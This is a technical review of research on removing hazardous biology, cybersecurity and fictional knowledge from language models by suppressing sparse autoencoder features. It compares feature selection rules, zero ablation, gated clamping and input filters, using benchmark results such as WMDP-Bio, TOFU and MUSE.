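Clamping has two steps: the encoder detects that a token relates to the harmful subject, and the software then pushes the activation along the feature's direction. Perhaps only the detection matters, and a large push in any direction would ruin the answer. Farrell and colleagues had reason to suspect this because Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai had taken a single direction out of a model's activations and recovered much of the knowledge RMU seemed to have removed. That result suggested that RMU works partly by detecting harmful prompts and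 swamping the activations.

To test whether the directions of the biology features matter for unlearning, Farrell and colleagues paired each biology feature with a random one. Whenever the encoder detected the biology feature, they clamped the random feature to a large negative value instead. In gemma-2-2b-it, this unlearned much less than clamping the biology features and increased loss on web text more, so the biology directions did contribute to the unlearning. In gemma-2b-it, the random directions worked just as well.

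The difference could come from the features used rather than from the models. The gemma-2-2b-it experiment used features from layer 3, chosen by how often they were active on each kind of text. The gemma-2b-it experiment used features from layer 9 that had already passed a test for causing no errors on MMLU questions. If the layer 9 features were rarely active on unrelated questions, even a random push triggered by them would rarely do harm there, and the encoder alone could account for the method's selectivity.

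Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, provide another sign that detection plus disruption can be enough. They clamped a feature associated with refusing requests to −500 in gemma-2-2b whenever any of ten other features, mostly about viruses and disease, was active. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio fell from 58.6% to 27.2%, close to guessing. Pushing the refusal feature down should make the model less likely to refuse, so refusals probably don't explain the drop.

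The gemma-2-2b-it result is harder to explain as general disruption, since random directions did worse on both measures. But it doesn't show that clamping removed the concept. Later layers may use these directions to detect biology, in which case a large negative value would give them a false signal about the subject. This would cause wrong answers to biology questions in particular, while leaving the underlying facts in the model. A multiple-choice score can't distinguish a false signal from lost knowledge, because both lead to wrong answers.

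A stricter control would compare directions that disrupt the model equally. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) did this for steering directions computed from contrasting examples of a behaviour. Across 109 settings, it compared these directions with three controls: random directions of the same length, directions computed after shuffling the examples' labels, and directions adjusted to change the model's output on unrelated prompts by the same amount. The real directions shifted the intended behaviour by 0.124 on average, while the controls produced shifts near zero. Those experiments did not try to remove knowledge, but the same matching would make the evidence on clamping clearer.

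### Harry Potter and the case for zero ablation

Farrell and colleagues state as a general finding that zero ablation is ineffective, but they cite only the experiment with feature 9163 and the bat question as evidence. *Sparse autoencoder feature ablation for unlearning*, a course project posted on the forum LessWrong, seems to contradict them. In that project, zeroing a single feature in Gemma-2-2b removed almost all signs that the model knew the Harry Potter books.

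The model continued prompts that alluded to the stories, and GPT-4 graded each continuation from 0 to 3 for familiarity with the stories. The table gives the average grade, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and the model's loss on web text and code.

| Feature zeroed | Familiarity | Loss on web text | Loss on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.177 | 2.44 | 1.10 |
| One at layer 3 | 0.010 | 2.93 | 1.42 |
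| One at layer 20 | 0.008 | 2.88 | 1.37 |
| One at layer 25 | 0.012 | 2.77 | 1.39 |

The losses on code suggest that something besides zeroing the feature affected the model. A Harry Potter feature should be inactive on nearly all computer code, so zeroing it should barely change the loss there, yet the loss on code rose by about 0.3 in every case. The most likely cause is the SAE itself. The project used the SAELens library, and according to SAELens' *Usage Guide*, users must explicitly switch on the reconstruction error to preserve the model's original behaviour. If the project left it off, the model was running on imperfect reconstructions throughout. Web-text loss rose by 0.33 to 0.49, less than the 0.886 that Farrell and colleagues measured when they replaced activations with reconstructions. The project did not run a comparison with the SAE attached and nothing zeroed, so its results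 can't show how much of the forgetting came from the feature.

Some of the effect may still have been real, at least in the later layers. The features at layers 20 and 25 directly raised the scores of words such as "Hogwarts" and "Dumbledore". Layer 25 is the model's last, so no later layer could restore what the researchers removed there. The grading also rewarded these words, since a continuation got full marks for any new name or detail unique to the books. A model could lose most of its score by no longer producing the names, even if it retained information about the plot. By contrast, the bat question required only a letter, and feature 9163 was halfway through the model, with nine layers after it.

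*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) supports this distinction. In Gemma 2 models, features that drive particular output words were much better for steering than features that respond to related input, even when the input features looked relevant. But this can't explain why the layer 3 feature, labelled as being about Prince Harry and Meghan Markle, caused almost the same drop in familiarity.

*Machine Unlearning Using Sparse Autoencoders*, a student project from Bau Lab, zeroed hundreds of features in the same model and found that the effect varied by layer. It measured perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on the first Harry Potter novel and on Wikipedia text with references to the series removed. Zeroing 180 features at layer 12 multiplied perplexity by 5.1 on the novel and 2.9 on Wikipedia. Zeroing 200 features at layer 25 multiplied it by 1.7 on the novel and 2.1 on Wikipedia, so the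 unrelated text was affected slightly more. Zeroing 439 features at layer 0 reduced the model's answers to gibberish.

Only the intervention at layer 12 was at all selective. The project left out the reconstruction error, and this omission probably caused part of the damage at every layer. After the layer 12 intervention, the model still identified Harry Potter as a fictional character in novels by a British author, but then repeated itself. Its answer about healthy diets also became repetitive.

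Hatua and colleagues provide better evidence that suppression can work without negative values. For TOFU's invented authors, they chose between 50 and 500 features that were more active on a target author than on the others. They multiplied the most distinctive feature by about 0.02 and the rest by factors that rose gradually to 1, so no value went below zero. Their average selectivity ratios were all above 1, and the highest was about 6, in Llama 3.2 1B.

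They too passed the SAE's output to the next layer without the reconstruction error. But both sets contain questions in the same format about invented authors, so the missing error should raise both losses by similar amounts and pull the ratio towards 1, which makes it an unlikely cause of a ratio of six. No layer was consistently best across their four models, which is evidence against a general rule that zeroing works in late layers. The number of features and the narrowness of the target seem to matter more than the layer. Zeroing one feature usually doesn't change a multiple-choice answer, but weakening many at once can selectively impair a model's recall of a narrow set of facts.

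## Choosing which features to suppress

Muhamed and colleagues used an SAE with about 16,000 features and got their best result on the biology questions by suppressing only 20 of them. Most methods run the forget set and the retain set through the model and select features that are more active on the forget set. But "more active" can mean active more often, more strongly or more exclusively, and these definitions can lead to quite different sets of features.

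### Four selection rules

Let p_i(F) be the share of forget-set tokens on which feature i is active, and m_i(F) its average activation over all forget-set tokens, including those where the feature is inactive. p_i(R) and m_i(R) are the same quantities for the retain set.

Farrell and colleagues selected features only by how often they were active. They discarded every feature whose p_i(R) exceeded a threshold, such as 1%, and ranked the rest by p_i(F).

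Hatua and colleagues ranked features by the difference between their mean activations,

c_i = m_i(F) − m_i(R)

which takes strength into account as well. This rule sets no limit on activity in the retain set, so a feature that is active almost everywhere can still rank highly if it is somewhat stronger on the forget set.

CRISP has two steps. Ashuach and colleagues first count the tokens on which each feature is active in each set, n_i(F) and n_i(R), and take the k features with the largest difference n_i(F) − n_i(R). Of these, they keep the ones that satisfy

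ρ_i = A_i(F) / (A_i(R) + ε) ≥ τ

where A_i is the sum of the feature's activations over a set, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and τ is a threshold. Counts and sums grow with the amount of text, so the two sets need to be about the same size.

DSG, the method of Muhamed and colleagues, computes each feature's average squared activation, E[f_i²], on the forget set and divides it by the same average on the retain set. For biology, it keeps the features in the top 5% by this ratio, about 800 of the 16,000, and then selects the 20 with the highest average squared activation on the forget set. CRISP instead filters by size first and then ranks by ratio.

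The rules can give very different results. Suppose, for example, that an SAE has three candidate features, each equally strong on both sets whenever it is active.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of forget tokens | 20% | 6% | 0.8% |
| Share of retain tokens | 5% | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Strength when active | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Difference of means | 0.30 | 0.165 | 0.079 |
| Ratio, forget to retain | 4 | 12 | 80 |
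| Average square on forget set | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.80 |

With a 1% threshold on the retain set, Farrell and colleagues' rule excludes X and ranks Y first. Ranking by the difference of means puts X first, and ranking by the ratio puts Z first. The results of the two-step rules depend on their settings. CRISP with k = 2 would select X and Y, and a ratio threshold of 10 would then leave only Y. If DSG's ratio filter removed only X, Z would rank above Y.

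X behaves like a feature for general scientific writing, and suppressing it would disturb one ordinary token in 20. Z is more like a feature for one laboratory technique. Suppressing it would do almost no harm to ordinary text but would leave more than 99% of the forget-set tokens untouched. Z's high ratio is also unreliable. In a retain set of 10,000 tokens, Z would be active about once, and a second occurrence would halve the ratio to 40. This is a good reason to combine the ratio with some measure of size, as CRISP and DSG both do.

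### The case for squared activations

Muhamed and colleagues justify squaring with Fisher information, a measure of how much data reveals about a parameter of a statistical model. They treat the SAE's decoder as such a model, one that predicts an activation with d entries, each with random noise of variance σ². The Fisher information about the direction of feature j, added up over its d entries, is then

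(d/σ²) · E[f_j²]

The rebuilt activation contains the term f_j v_j, so a small change to the direction v_j moves the reconstruction further when f_j is large. This result is about the SAE, and a second theorem connects it to the language model's output. It assumes that setting feature j to a value a shifts the output by a·u_j, where the vector u_j is the same in every context, and that the output has Gaussian noise (again with variance σ²). Under those assumptions, zeroing the feature changes the distribution of outputs by

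(‖u_j‖² / 2σ²) · E[f_j²]

as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

A virus feature is unlikely to affect a language model in the same way in every context. Even if it did, ‖u_j‖ could differ between features, so a larger average square would not necessarily mean a larger effect, as Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge. ‖u_j‖ cancels out of the ratio between the forget and retain sets, so the theorem supports DSG's first step, the ratio filter, better than its second, which ranks features by their average squares.

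The theorem also assumes zero ablation, whereas DSG clamps features to large negative values, −500 in its best biology setting. Muhamed and colleagues note that for a clamp at −c, (f_j + c)² replaces f_j². With c = 500, a feature active at 10 gives 510² and one active at 2 gives 502², a difference of only about 3%. If the clamp applies only where a feature is active, the predicted effect therefore depends far more on how often the feature is active, which is what Farrell and colleagues' simpler rule measures, than on how strongly. In the invented example, even a clamp at −20 changes the order. Assuming equal sensitivity, the predicted effects of X, Y and Z on the forget set are 97, 32 and 7, so Z drops from joint first to last.

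The DSG rule nevertheless did better in a direct comparison. Muhamed and colleagues applied the same unconditional clamp to features chosen by each rule in gemma-2-2b-it. The DSG rule's features gave WMDP-Bio accuracy 8% lower on average, with similar MMLU scores. The two rules differ in several ways, so the improvement may have come from the ratio rather than the squares. It was also much smaller than DSG's overall lead. At their best settings, DSG scored 29.64% on the filtered biology questions and Farrell and colleagues' method scored 59.22%. Most of that gap probably comes from DSG's gate, which applies the clamp only to flagged inputs.

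### What the forget set is compared with

The choice of retain set can matter as much as the formula. Farrell et al. and Muhamed et al. both compared papers related to biological weapons with Wikipedia. Features for journal prose or harmless cell biology are also more active on such papers than on Wikipedia, so they can score as high as features for pathogens.

Ashuach and colleagues avoided much of this by using PubMed abstracts for both sets, with expert-level virology in the forget set and general biology in the retain set. They then examined the features at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B. The features most specific to the forget set mainly concerned viruses, disease transmission and biological threats, while those most specific to the retain set concerned subjects such as anatomy and research methods. Features common to both sets mostly tracked formatting. If they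 had used Wikipedia as the retain set, they would probably have targeted some of the anatomy and research features too.

### Training features for a narrow target

A selection rule can choose only among the features that an SAE has learned. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, argue that ordinary SAE training tends to neglect narrow targets, such as everything a model knows about one person. Suppose that an activation is the sum of separate, uncorrelated components, one for each concept. Let E_j be the average squared length of component j, which they call its energy, and C_j the fraction of that energy the SAE captures. The reconstruction loss is then

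L = Σ_j E_j (1 − C_j)

Suppose a common background concept has an energy of 329 and the target has an energy of 1. Capturing another 1% of the background lowers the loss by 3.29, while capturing the whole target lowers it by only 1. Training therefore favours the background, even if the target strongly affects the model's answers.

The figure of 329 comes from a measurement four layers from the end of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. Zehavi and colleagues found the three directions along which activations on retained and Wikipedia text varied most, with a combined variance of 3,787,695. After they removed these directions from the forget-set activations, the three strongest remaining directions had a combined variance of 11,517, about 329 times less. They point out that what remains is not purely the target concept, though the gap was far larger than for a random split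 of the same data.

The measurement also seems to use raw activations, whereas Zehavi and colleagues trained their SAEs on activations rescaled to give every dimension the same variance. After rescaling, the total variance would be about equal to the number of dimensions, a few thousand at most. The imbalance during SAE training may therefore have been much smaller.

Their remedy, SCALPEL, is an SAE with an extra training objective. For each TOFU author to be forgotten, they generated many versions of the same facts, using 16 templates such as biographies and multi-step questions, and translated them into French, Spanish or German and back. Names, dates and titles stayed fixed while the wording changed. Training then compares the feature activations of different tokens. It rewards similarity between tokens from texts about the same author (positives) and penalises similarity to tokens from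 retained authors or Wikipedia (negatives). For each token, the added loss is

ℓ = −log( A⁺ / (A⁺ + A⁻) )

where A⁺ is the sum of exp(similarity/T) over the positives, A⁻ is the same sum over the negatives, and T is a constant. With one positive, one negative and T = 0.5, a token that is equally similar to both has a loss of 0.69. If the similarities are 0.9 to the positive and 0.1 to the negative, the loss falls to 0.18. An author's feature can lower this loss considerably even if it contributes little to reconstruction.

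SCALPEL also divides its features into a common block and a target-specific block, and considers only the second for suppression. It scores each feature in that block by the ratio of its mean activation on the author to its mean activation on background text. While the model runs, it subtracts α times each selected feature's contribution, so α = 1 is zero ablation and larger values make the contribution negative. Because the subtraction is proportional to the feature's activation, a high ratio limits the side effects, which is not guaranteed when features are clamped to a fixed negative value. For example, if every selected feature has a ratio of at least 20, the average shift on background text is at most α/20 times the features' combined mean activation on the author.

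The features became more specific. In Qwen, the average ratio of the five best features per author was 1.9 for an ordinary SAE, 4.0 for an SAE with contrastive training alone and 24.5 for SCALPEL. Zehavi and colleagues tuned each method using a margin, which is the average probability the model gave to correct answers on retained and held-out questions minus the same average for the authors it should forget. SCALPEL's best margin on Qwen was 0.526, close to RMU's 0.531 and far above the ordinary SAE's 0.073. Results on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct were similar. The problem was much less severe on Gemma-2-2B-it, where the ordinary SAE reached 0.313.

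The split into two blocks seems to have contributed little to forgetting. Contrastive training alone had a margin of 0.528 on Qwen, slightly higher than SCALPEL's, even though its best features were only about a sixth as selective. Making features more selective may not help beyond a certain point.

The ordinary SAEs in this comparison were small, with at most 8,192 features, and were trained on TOFU and Wikipedia text, so their failure is weak evidence about large public collections such as Gemma Scope. Zehavi and colleagues have not tested SCALPEL on WMDP-Bio, and they expect its advantage to shrink when the target accounts for more of the activation, as a broad subject like virology might. Developers also have to retrain SCALPEL whenever they want a model to forget something new, which they don't have to do with public SAEs.

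### How many features an SAE needs

Another way to get more specific features is to train an SAE with more of them. Hatua and colleagues tested this by training SAEs of five sizes on every layer of three GPT-2 models (an older family from OpenAI) and Llama 3.2 1B. The table gives the SAEs' selectivity ratios on TOFU, averaged over layers.

| Features in SAE | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | Llama 3.2 1B |
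|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 2.34 | 2.55 | 1.08 | 3.08 |
| 8K | 2.27 | 2.60 | 1.10 | 3.57 |
| 16K | 2.17 | 2.62 | 4.32 | 4.35 |
| 32K | 2.06 | 2.92 | 5.18 | 4.63 |
| 64K | 2.03 | 3.48 | 5.52 | 6.06 |

Using more features roughly doubled selectivity in Llama and raised it fivefold in GPT-2 Large. In GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters, selectivity fell slightly. The gain in GPT-2 Medium is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval at 64K runs from about 2.6 to 4.3. Selectivity also varied considerably with the layer, but no layer was best across the four models, so developers would have to search for a good one for each model.

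Hatua and colleagues suggest that larger SAEs help when they separate the features for the target author from those for other authors. They measured separation with the Jaccard overlap, the number of features active on both sets of text divided by the number active on either. Among the 2,048 features with the highest difference of means, increasing the SAE's size from 4K to 64K features lowered the overlap from 0.90 to 0.47 in GPT-2 Large but raised it from 0.89 to nearly 1 in GPT-2 Small.

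The explanation fits the results only loosely. In Llama, the same overlap rose from 0.91 to 0.95 between 4K and 16K while selectivity improved, although overlap among all active features fell sharply. In GPT-2 Large, it fell by about 0.1 between 4K and 8K, where selectivity did not improve, and again between 8K and 16K, where selectivity nearly quadrupled. The number of suppressed features may also matter, since suppressing 500 features affects about an eighth of a 4K dictionary but less than 1% of a 64K one.

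These results may also depend on the particular SAEs used. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on different amounts of data and checked how many of their features closely matched those of a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of features matched after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, even though reconstruction was already close to the reference. Of the eight kinds of evaluation in the paper, unlearning was the most sensitive to the SAE's configuration. A list of features to suppress is therefore specific to one SAE, and success with it is weak evidence that another SAE of the same model would work as well.

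### How far labels can be trusted

Choosing features by their labels would be simpler because it wouldn't require a forget set, but a label may not show that a feature is relevant. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE features, provides automatically written labels. When Ashuach and colleagues looked up the features CRISP had selected at layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B, two seemed unrelated to biological weapons. Feature 4008 was labeled as being about flowers, and feature 11127 as being about financial crises.

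Feature 4008 was also active on passages about viral replication and genome transcription, and feature 11127 on passages about poisoning and terrorism, which explains why CRISP chose them. The SAE may have merged unrelated concepts into one feature, or the labels may describe only part of a broader concept. Either way, someone searching the labels for "virus" would have missed both features. If the features do mix unrelated concepts, suppressing them could also damage what the model writes about flowers or finance, and standard tests of unlearning probably wouldn't detect this.

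Muhamed and colleagues had more success with labels. They searched Neuronpedia for "Biology" and "Cybersecurity", took the 20 most relevant features for each, and used them in DSG without forget or retain texts. On gemma-2-2b-it, this version still outperformed RMU and the method from Farrell and colleagues. However, they had to try several thresholds for the gate, and the best was 60% for biology and 20% for cybersecurity. Their MMLU questions also left out biology in the biology experiment and computer science in the cybersecurity experiment, so indiscriminately suppressing features related to those subjects could also have scored well.

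Even an accurate label can mislead, because it usually describes the text that activates a feature and not what the feature does to the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* measures the two separately. It first finds the 20 tokens that a feature's direction most promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are among these 20. For the output score, the researchers strongly raise the feature while the model processes a neutral phrase, "In my experience,", and measure the increase in probability of the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens, weighted by its rank.

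Few features in Gemma 2 had both a high input score and a high output score. A feature at layer 8 that responded to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero, and amplifying it far enough made the model repeat "school". A feature at layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produced coherent sentences about hair. Output scores were generally near zero in the first half of the model, including layer 3, where Farrell and colleagues suppressed biology features in gemma-2-2b-it, as did Muhamed and colleagues. A feature with a low output score can therefore still be useful for unlearning, perhaps because later layers need it to recognise the subject even though it doesn't promote any particular word.

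Features can be labelled more reliably using tags written by people. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched features in Gemma-2-9B-it with users' tags for posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They labelled a feature with a tag if how often the feature occurred in a post predicted well whether the post had that tag. Amplifying these features moved the model's text towards the labelled subject almost as reliably as prompting did. Randomly chosen features with Neuronpedia labels did not come as close to prompting. Part of the improvement came from choosing better features, because the selected features also did better than random ones when both kept their Neuronpedia labels.

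### Whether an SAE is needed at all

With a forget set and a retain set, researchers can find a direction without training an SAE. The simplest method, difference-in-means, subtracts the average activation on one set from the average on the other:

w = mean of h on F − mean of h on R

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared difference-in-means with SAEs, fine-tuning and prompting on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each test used 500 concepts taken from the labels of Gemma Scope features, with 144 generated training examples per concept. One task was to detect a concept in a text, and the other was to steer the model into writing about it. A language model rated the steered text from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was, and the overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Difference-in-means was among the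 best methods for detection, prompting was the best for steering, and SAEs were not competitive at either.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* argues that AxBench used poorly chosen features, and reruns the steering test using only features above a minimum output score. The table shows results for Gemma-2-9B-it. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute because it trains only small additional matrices.

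| Steering method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The paper describes this as a two- to threefold improvement, but much of the gain came before any filtering. At layer 31, the rerun alone raised the score from 0.140 to 0.387, and the filter added a further 0.083. The filter drops concepts whose features have low output scores, while the difference-in-means figures still cover all 500. SAEs can evidently steer much better than AxBench suggested, but the table doesn't show that they beat difference-in-means on the same concepts. A developer who needs to suppress a particular subject can't skip that subject just because the SAE has no good feature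 for it.

Jørgensen and Hansen's features, which were labeled using Stack Exchange, came close to the LoRA score on the same benchmark but scored below prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen still regard steering as "controlled damage" to a model and doubt that it is useful in production. But unlearning is meant to do some damage, and prompting is a less relevant comparison because a user may be able to get the model to ignore its instructions. These experiments also tested whether a feature can introduce a subject, which is a different task from removing knowledge of it.

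For unlearning, the two approaches are closer than they look. Replacing h with the SAE's sum of features turns the difference-in-means direction into

w = Σ_i c_i v_i + (difference in mean reconstruction error)

where c_i is the difference of mean activations that Hatua and colleagues use to rank features. Their rule picks out the features with the largest weights in the plain direction. An SAE lets researchers leave out features for writing style or harmless biology and act only on tokens where the remaining features are active. In exchange, they lose whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, which the plain direction still contains.

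It is still unclear whether this trade is worthwhile for hazardous knowledge. In 2024, Farrell and colleagues proposed comparing their method with steering based on pairs of biology and non-biology prompts. The papers that introduced DSG, CRISP and SCALPEL compare them with fine-tuning methods, and in some cases with other SAEs, but none includes difference-in-means.

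## Suppressing features only on flagged inputs

Even a well-chosen virus feature is active on some harmless text, such as an exam question about flu in old age, and clamping it there can spoil the answer. Gated clamping first checks whether an input belongs to the harmful subject, and clamps features only if it does. Ungated clamping did worse than RMU on the WMDP benchmark, and gated clamping did better. But gated clamping closely resembles an input filter, an older and simpler safeguard that leaves the model unchanged.

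### From single activations to whole inputs

In March 2025, Khoriaty and colleagues tried two methods that clamp features more selectively, using gemma-2-2b (the version without chat training) and an SAE on layer 7. Farrell and colleagues had clamped a feature wherever its activation was above zero. Khoriaty and colleagues report that features were rarely at exactly zero, which is odd because SAE training is meant to keep nearly all features at zero. They concluded that the old rule clamped too often, so their Clamp Prime method ignores very small activations. Their other method, the Refusal Clamp, pushes down a refusal feature whenever any of ten detector features has an activation above 0.05.

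| gemma-2-2b | WMDP-Bio | MMLU subset | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 58.60% | 57.10% | 0 |
| RMU | 31.50% | 58.34% | 0.807 |
| Clamp Prime | 29.85% | 55.17% | 0.796 |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.18% | 53.52% | 0.823 |

The combined score multiplies the share of above-chance MMLU accuracy that the model keeps by the share of above-chance WMDP-Bio accuracy that it loses. Refusal Clamp scores slightly higher than RMU, although it removes about an eighth of the model's above-chance MMLU accuracy and RMU removes none.

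That drawback probably arises partly because the method tests one activation at a time, so a single passing mention can trigger the clamp. The ten detectors also cover more than biological weapons. According to their labels, one responds to mental health during the COVID-19 pandemic and another to safety rules in public spaces.

DSG, the method of Muhamed and colleagues, looks at the whole input instead. It works in four steps:

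1. Choose a small set S of features, usually 20, that are much more active on the forget set than on the retain set.
2. For each text x in the retain set, compute the share of its T tokens on which at least one chosen feature is active:

   ρ(x) = (number of tokens with f_j > 0 for some j in S) / T

3. Set a threshold τ at a high percentile of these shares, usually the 95th, so that about 5% of retain-set texts exceed it.
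4. Compute ρ for each new input. If it exceeds τ, set every chosen feature to −c on every token. Otherwise change nothing.

If a question has 40 tokens and at least one chosen feature is active on 12 of them, its share is 0.3. If τ is 0.2, DSG clamps the chosen features on all 40 tokens, including the 28 where none was active.

This last detail makes the edit much cruder than the gate. Each token's activation shifts by the sum of (f_j + c)v_j over the chosen features. With c at 500, as in the best biology setting, the features' own activations probably make little difference, so the edit is close to adding the same large vector at every token of every flagged input. With 20 features at right angles to one another, that vector's length would be about 2,236. DSG therefore uses the SAE mainly to recognise the subject.

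### When a threshold is the best test

Muhamed and colleagues justify the threshold with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about deciding between two hypotheses. Let p_F(x) and p_R(x) be the probabilities of seeing input x among forget-set and retain-set texts. Suppose a developer will accept a false-alarm rate of at most α. The lemma says that the test with the highest detection rate flags the inputs for which p_F(x)/p_R(x) is largest. DSG doesn't know this ratio and uses ρ instead, so the result carries over only if

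p_F(x)/p_R(x) = g(ρ(x))

for some function g that never decreases. Ranking inputs by ρ is then as good as ranking them by the ratio.

The assumption is strong because it implies that any two inputs with the same share of active tokens are equally suspicious. For example, one question might contain six tokens about altering a virus in the laboratory, and another of equal length might contain six about flu symptoms. If chosen features are active on all of these tokens, DSG treats the questions alike. A test that gave more weight to the more informative features could do better. The share also depends on the surrounding text, so a short passage about pathogens may not push a long, otherwise harmless document over the threshold.

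Even if the assumption holds, the 5% false-alarm rate applies only to texts like the Wikipedia articles in the retain set. Muhamed and colleagues compared ρ on Wikipedia and on MMLU questions using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The distance was 0.38, so a 5% rate on Wikipedia could in principle be as high as 43% on MMLU. Counting active tokens, instead of taking their share as ρ does, would have given a much worse distance of 0.88. A large distance is desirable between Wikipedia and the WMDP biology questions, and there it was 0.90 using the share but only 0.41 using the count.

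### DSG's results

The table shows results for gemma-2-2b-it on the filtered questions, all of which the unmodified model answers correctly. The MMLU questions differ slightly between the two experiments.

| Method | WMDP-Bio | MMLU | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ungated clamping (Farrell and colleagues) | 59.22% | 99.03% | 52.73% | 99.19% |
| RMU | 50.00% | 99.47% | 88.00% | 99.19% |
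| DSG | 29.64% | 99.34% | 26.74% | 99.73% |

These scores give a rough idea of how often the gate was right. If the model answers clamped questions at chance, a score of 29.64% implies that the gate flagged about 94% of the biology questions. On MMLU, the model got only two of 305 questions wrong, both in human aging, so the gate probably flagged about three, or 1%. The MMLU questions included no biology, so the gate's false-alarm rate on harmless biology questions is unknown.

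RMU's poor result on cybersecurity may be due more to the set-up than to RMU itself. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that the forget set was too small for RMU. In a comparison by Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the unfiltered questions from 43.10% to 28.20%, close to chance, and its MMLU score by 1.4 points.

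MUSE is a harder test of the gate because its forget and retain sets are alike. On gemma-2-2b-it fine-tuned on the news articles, DSG cut the score for knowledge of the forget set from 29.51 to 0.44, while the score for the retain set fell only from 26.78 to 25.65. On the Harry Potter novels, the forget score fell from 33.90 to 1.79, and the score for the retain set, a fan wiki, didn't fall. Since both sets of questions concern the same stories, the gate must have responded to something narrower than the subject, perhaps the wording.

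DSG was much less successful at stopping the model from reciting passages word for word, with the recitation score falling by only about 44% on each half of the benchmark. For the news articles, Muhamed and colleagues had already lowered the gate's threshold to the 90th percentile to prevent more recitation, which suggests that the gate was missing some passages. DSG also missed the benchmark's target range for hiding whether a text had been in the training data, though it came closer than most other methods.

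Developers may have to remove new material repeatedly, and fine-tuning methods tend to do more damage with each round. Muhamed and colleagues tested this with four separate batches of news articles. One version of DSG pooled the statistics from all batches and chose a new set of 20 features each time, while another kept the old features and added new ones. Both stayed stable. DSG never changes the weights, so damage can't build up in them. Adding features makes more inputs look suspicious. Recomputing the threshold keeps the false-alarm rate on the retain set constant, but the gate may then miss more of the inputs it should catch.

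The version of DSG that chose features by their labels alone also beat RMU, but its features were so broad that a gate built from them responds to whole fields. The labels of its 20 biology features include "Scientific terms and concepts related to biology" and many variations on cells, genes and laboratory research. One of the cybersecurity features has a label about technology in general, and another has a label about national security officials.

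### How much the gate contributes

DSG chooses features differently from Farrell and colleagues' method, so the comparison in the table doesn't isolate the gate's effect. Muhamed and colleagues therefore clamped DSG's features, 20 or 30 at a time, with and without the gate. Without the gate, clamps stronger than −100 removed the biology knowledge but also lowered MMLU accuracy. With it, WMDP-Bio accuracy fell at least as far, and MMLU accuracy stayed above 99%. The threshold worked best between the 90th and 95th percentiles. Higher thresholds left more biology questions unflagged, and lower ones did more harm to performance on other topics.

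With the gate in place, the strength of the clamp hardly mattered. Most of the forgetting had already happened at −25, and results barely changed between −100 and −500. This looks more like general disruption, in which any large enough push ruins the answer, than precise cancellation of a concept, which should work better at some strengths than at others. Putting random directions behind the same gate would be a good test. Farrell and colleagues tested random directions with ungated clamping, but none of the DSG ablations includes them.

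The gate adds little to the running time. DSG made gemma-2-2b-it about 4% to 7% slower, and nearly all of the slowdown came from running the SAE.

### False alarms when harmful requests are rare

Benchmarks contain hundreds of hazardous questions, but a public chatbot may receive very few among millions of harmless ones. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a gate catches 95% of harmful requests but wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, the gate would catch 95 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 50,000 harmless ones, or more than 500 for each harmful request it catches.

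The measured false-alarm rates are lower. Turani and colleagues tested a gate on TOFU's invented authors and found that it flagged 86% of the questions about authors to be forgotten and 1% of unrelated ones. At those rates, the same million requests would produce about 116 false alarms for each harmful request caught. DSG's estimated rates on biology, 94% and 1%, would produce about 106. So even a gate that performs well on a benchmark would mostly flag harmless requests, unless harmful ones are far more common than one in 10,000.

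False alarms would affect some users more than others. Someone asking about French history would almost never trigger one, while a nurse or a biology student might trigger them often. A user who gets a refusal knows that something was blocked, but a clamped model may confidently give a wrong answer, as one did on Farrell and colleagues' question about bats.

### Whether a gated clamp is just an input filter

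If the gate accounts for most of the method's success, a developer could keep it and replace the clamp with a refusal. Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024), in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, had found that simple guardrails could rival fine-tuning on unlearning benchmarks. On one benchmark, TOFU, they blocked any answer from a fine-tuned Llama-2 model that contained the name of an author to be forgotten. With two such authors, this keyword filter blocked every answer it should have and no others. With 20, it blocked 92% of the answers it should have and still no others. Thaker and colleagues accept that a filter can't satisfy a definition of unlearning based on retraining, but argue that it may be enough when users can reach the model only through a company's servers. They assumed that users would not try to get around the filter.

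Filters also handle repeated unlearning requests easily. One of the baselines in *ICCU* (2026), a paper on continual unlearning, is a language model that receives a list of authors and decides whether a question refers to any of them. Each new request to forget an author just adds a name to the list.

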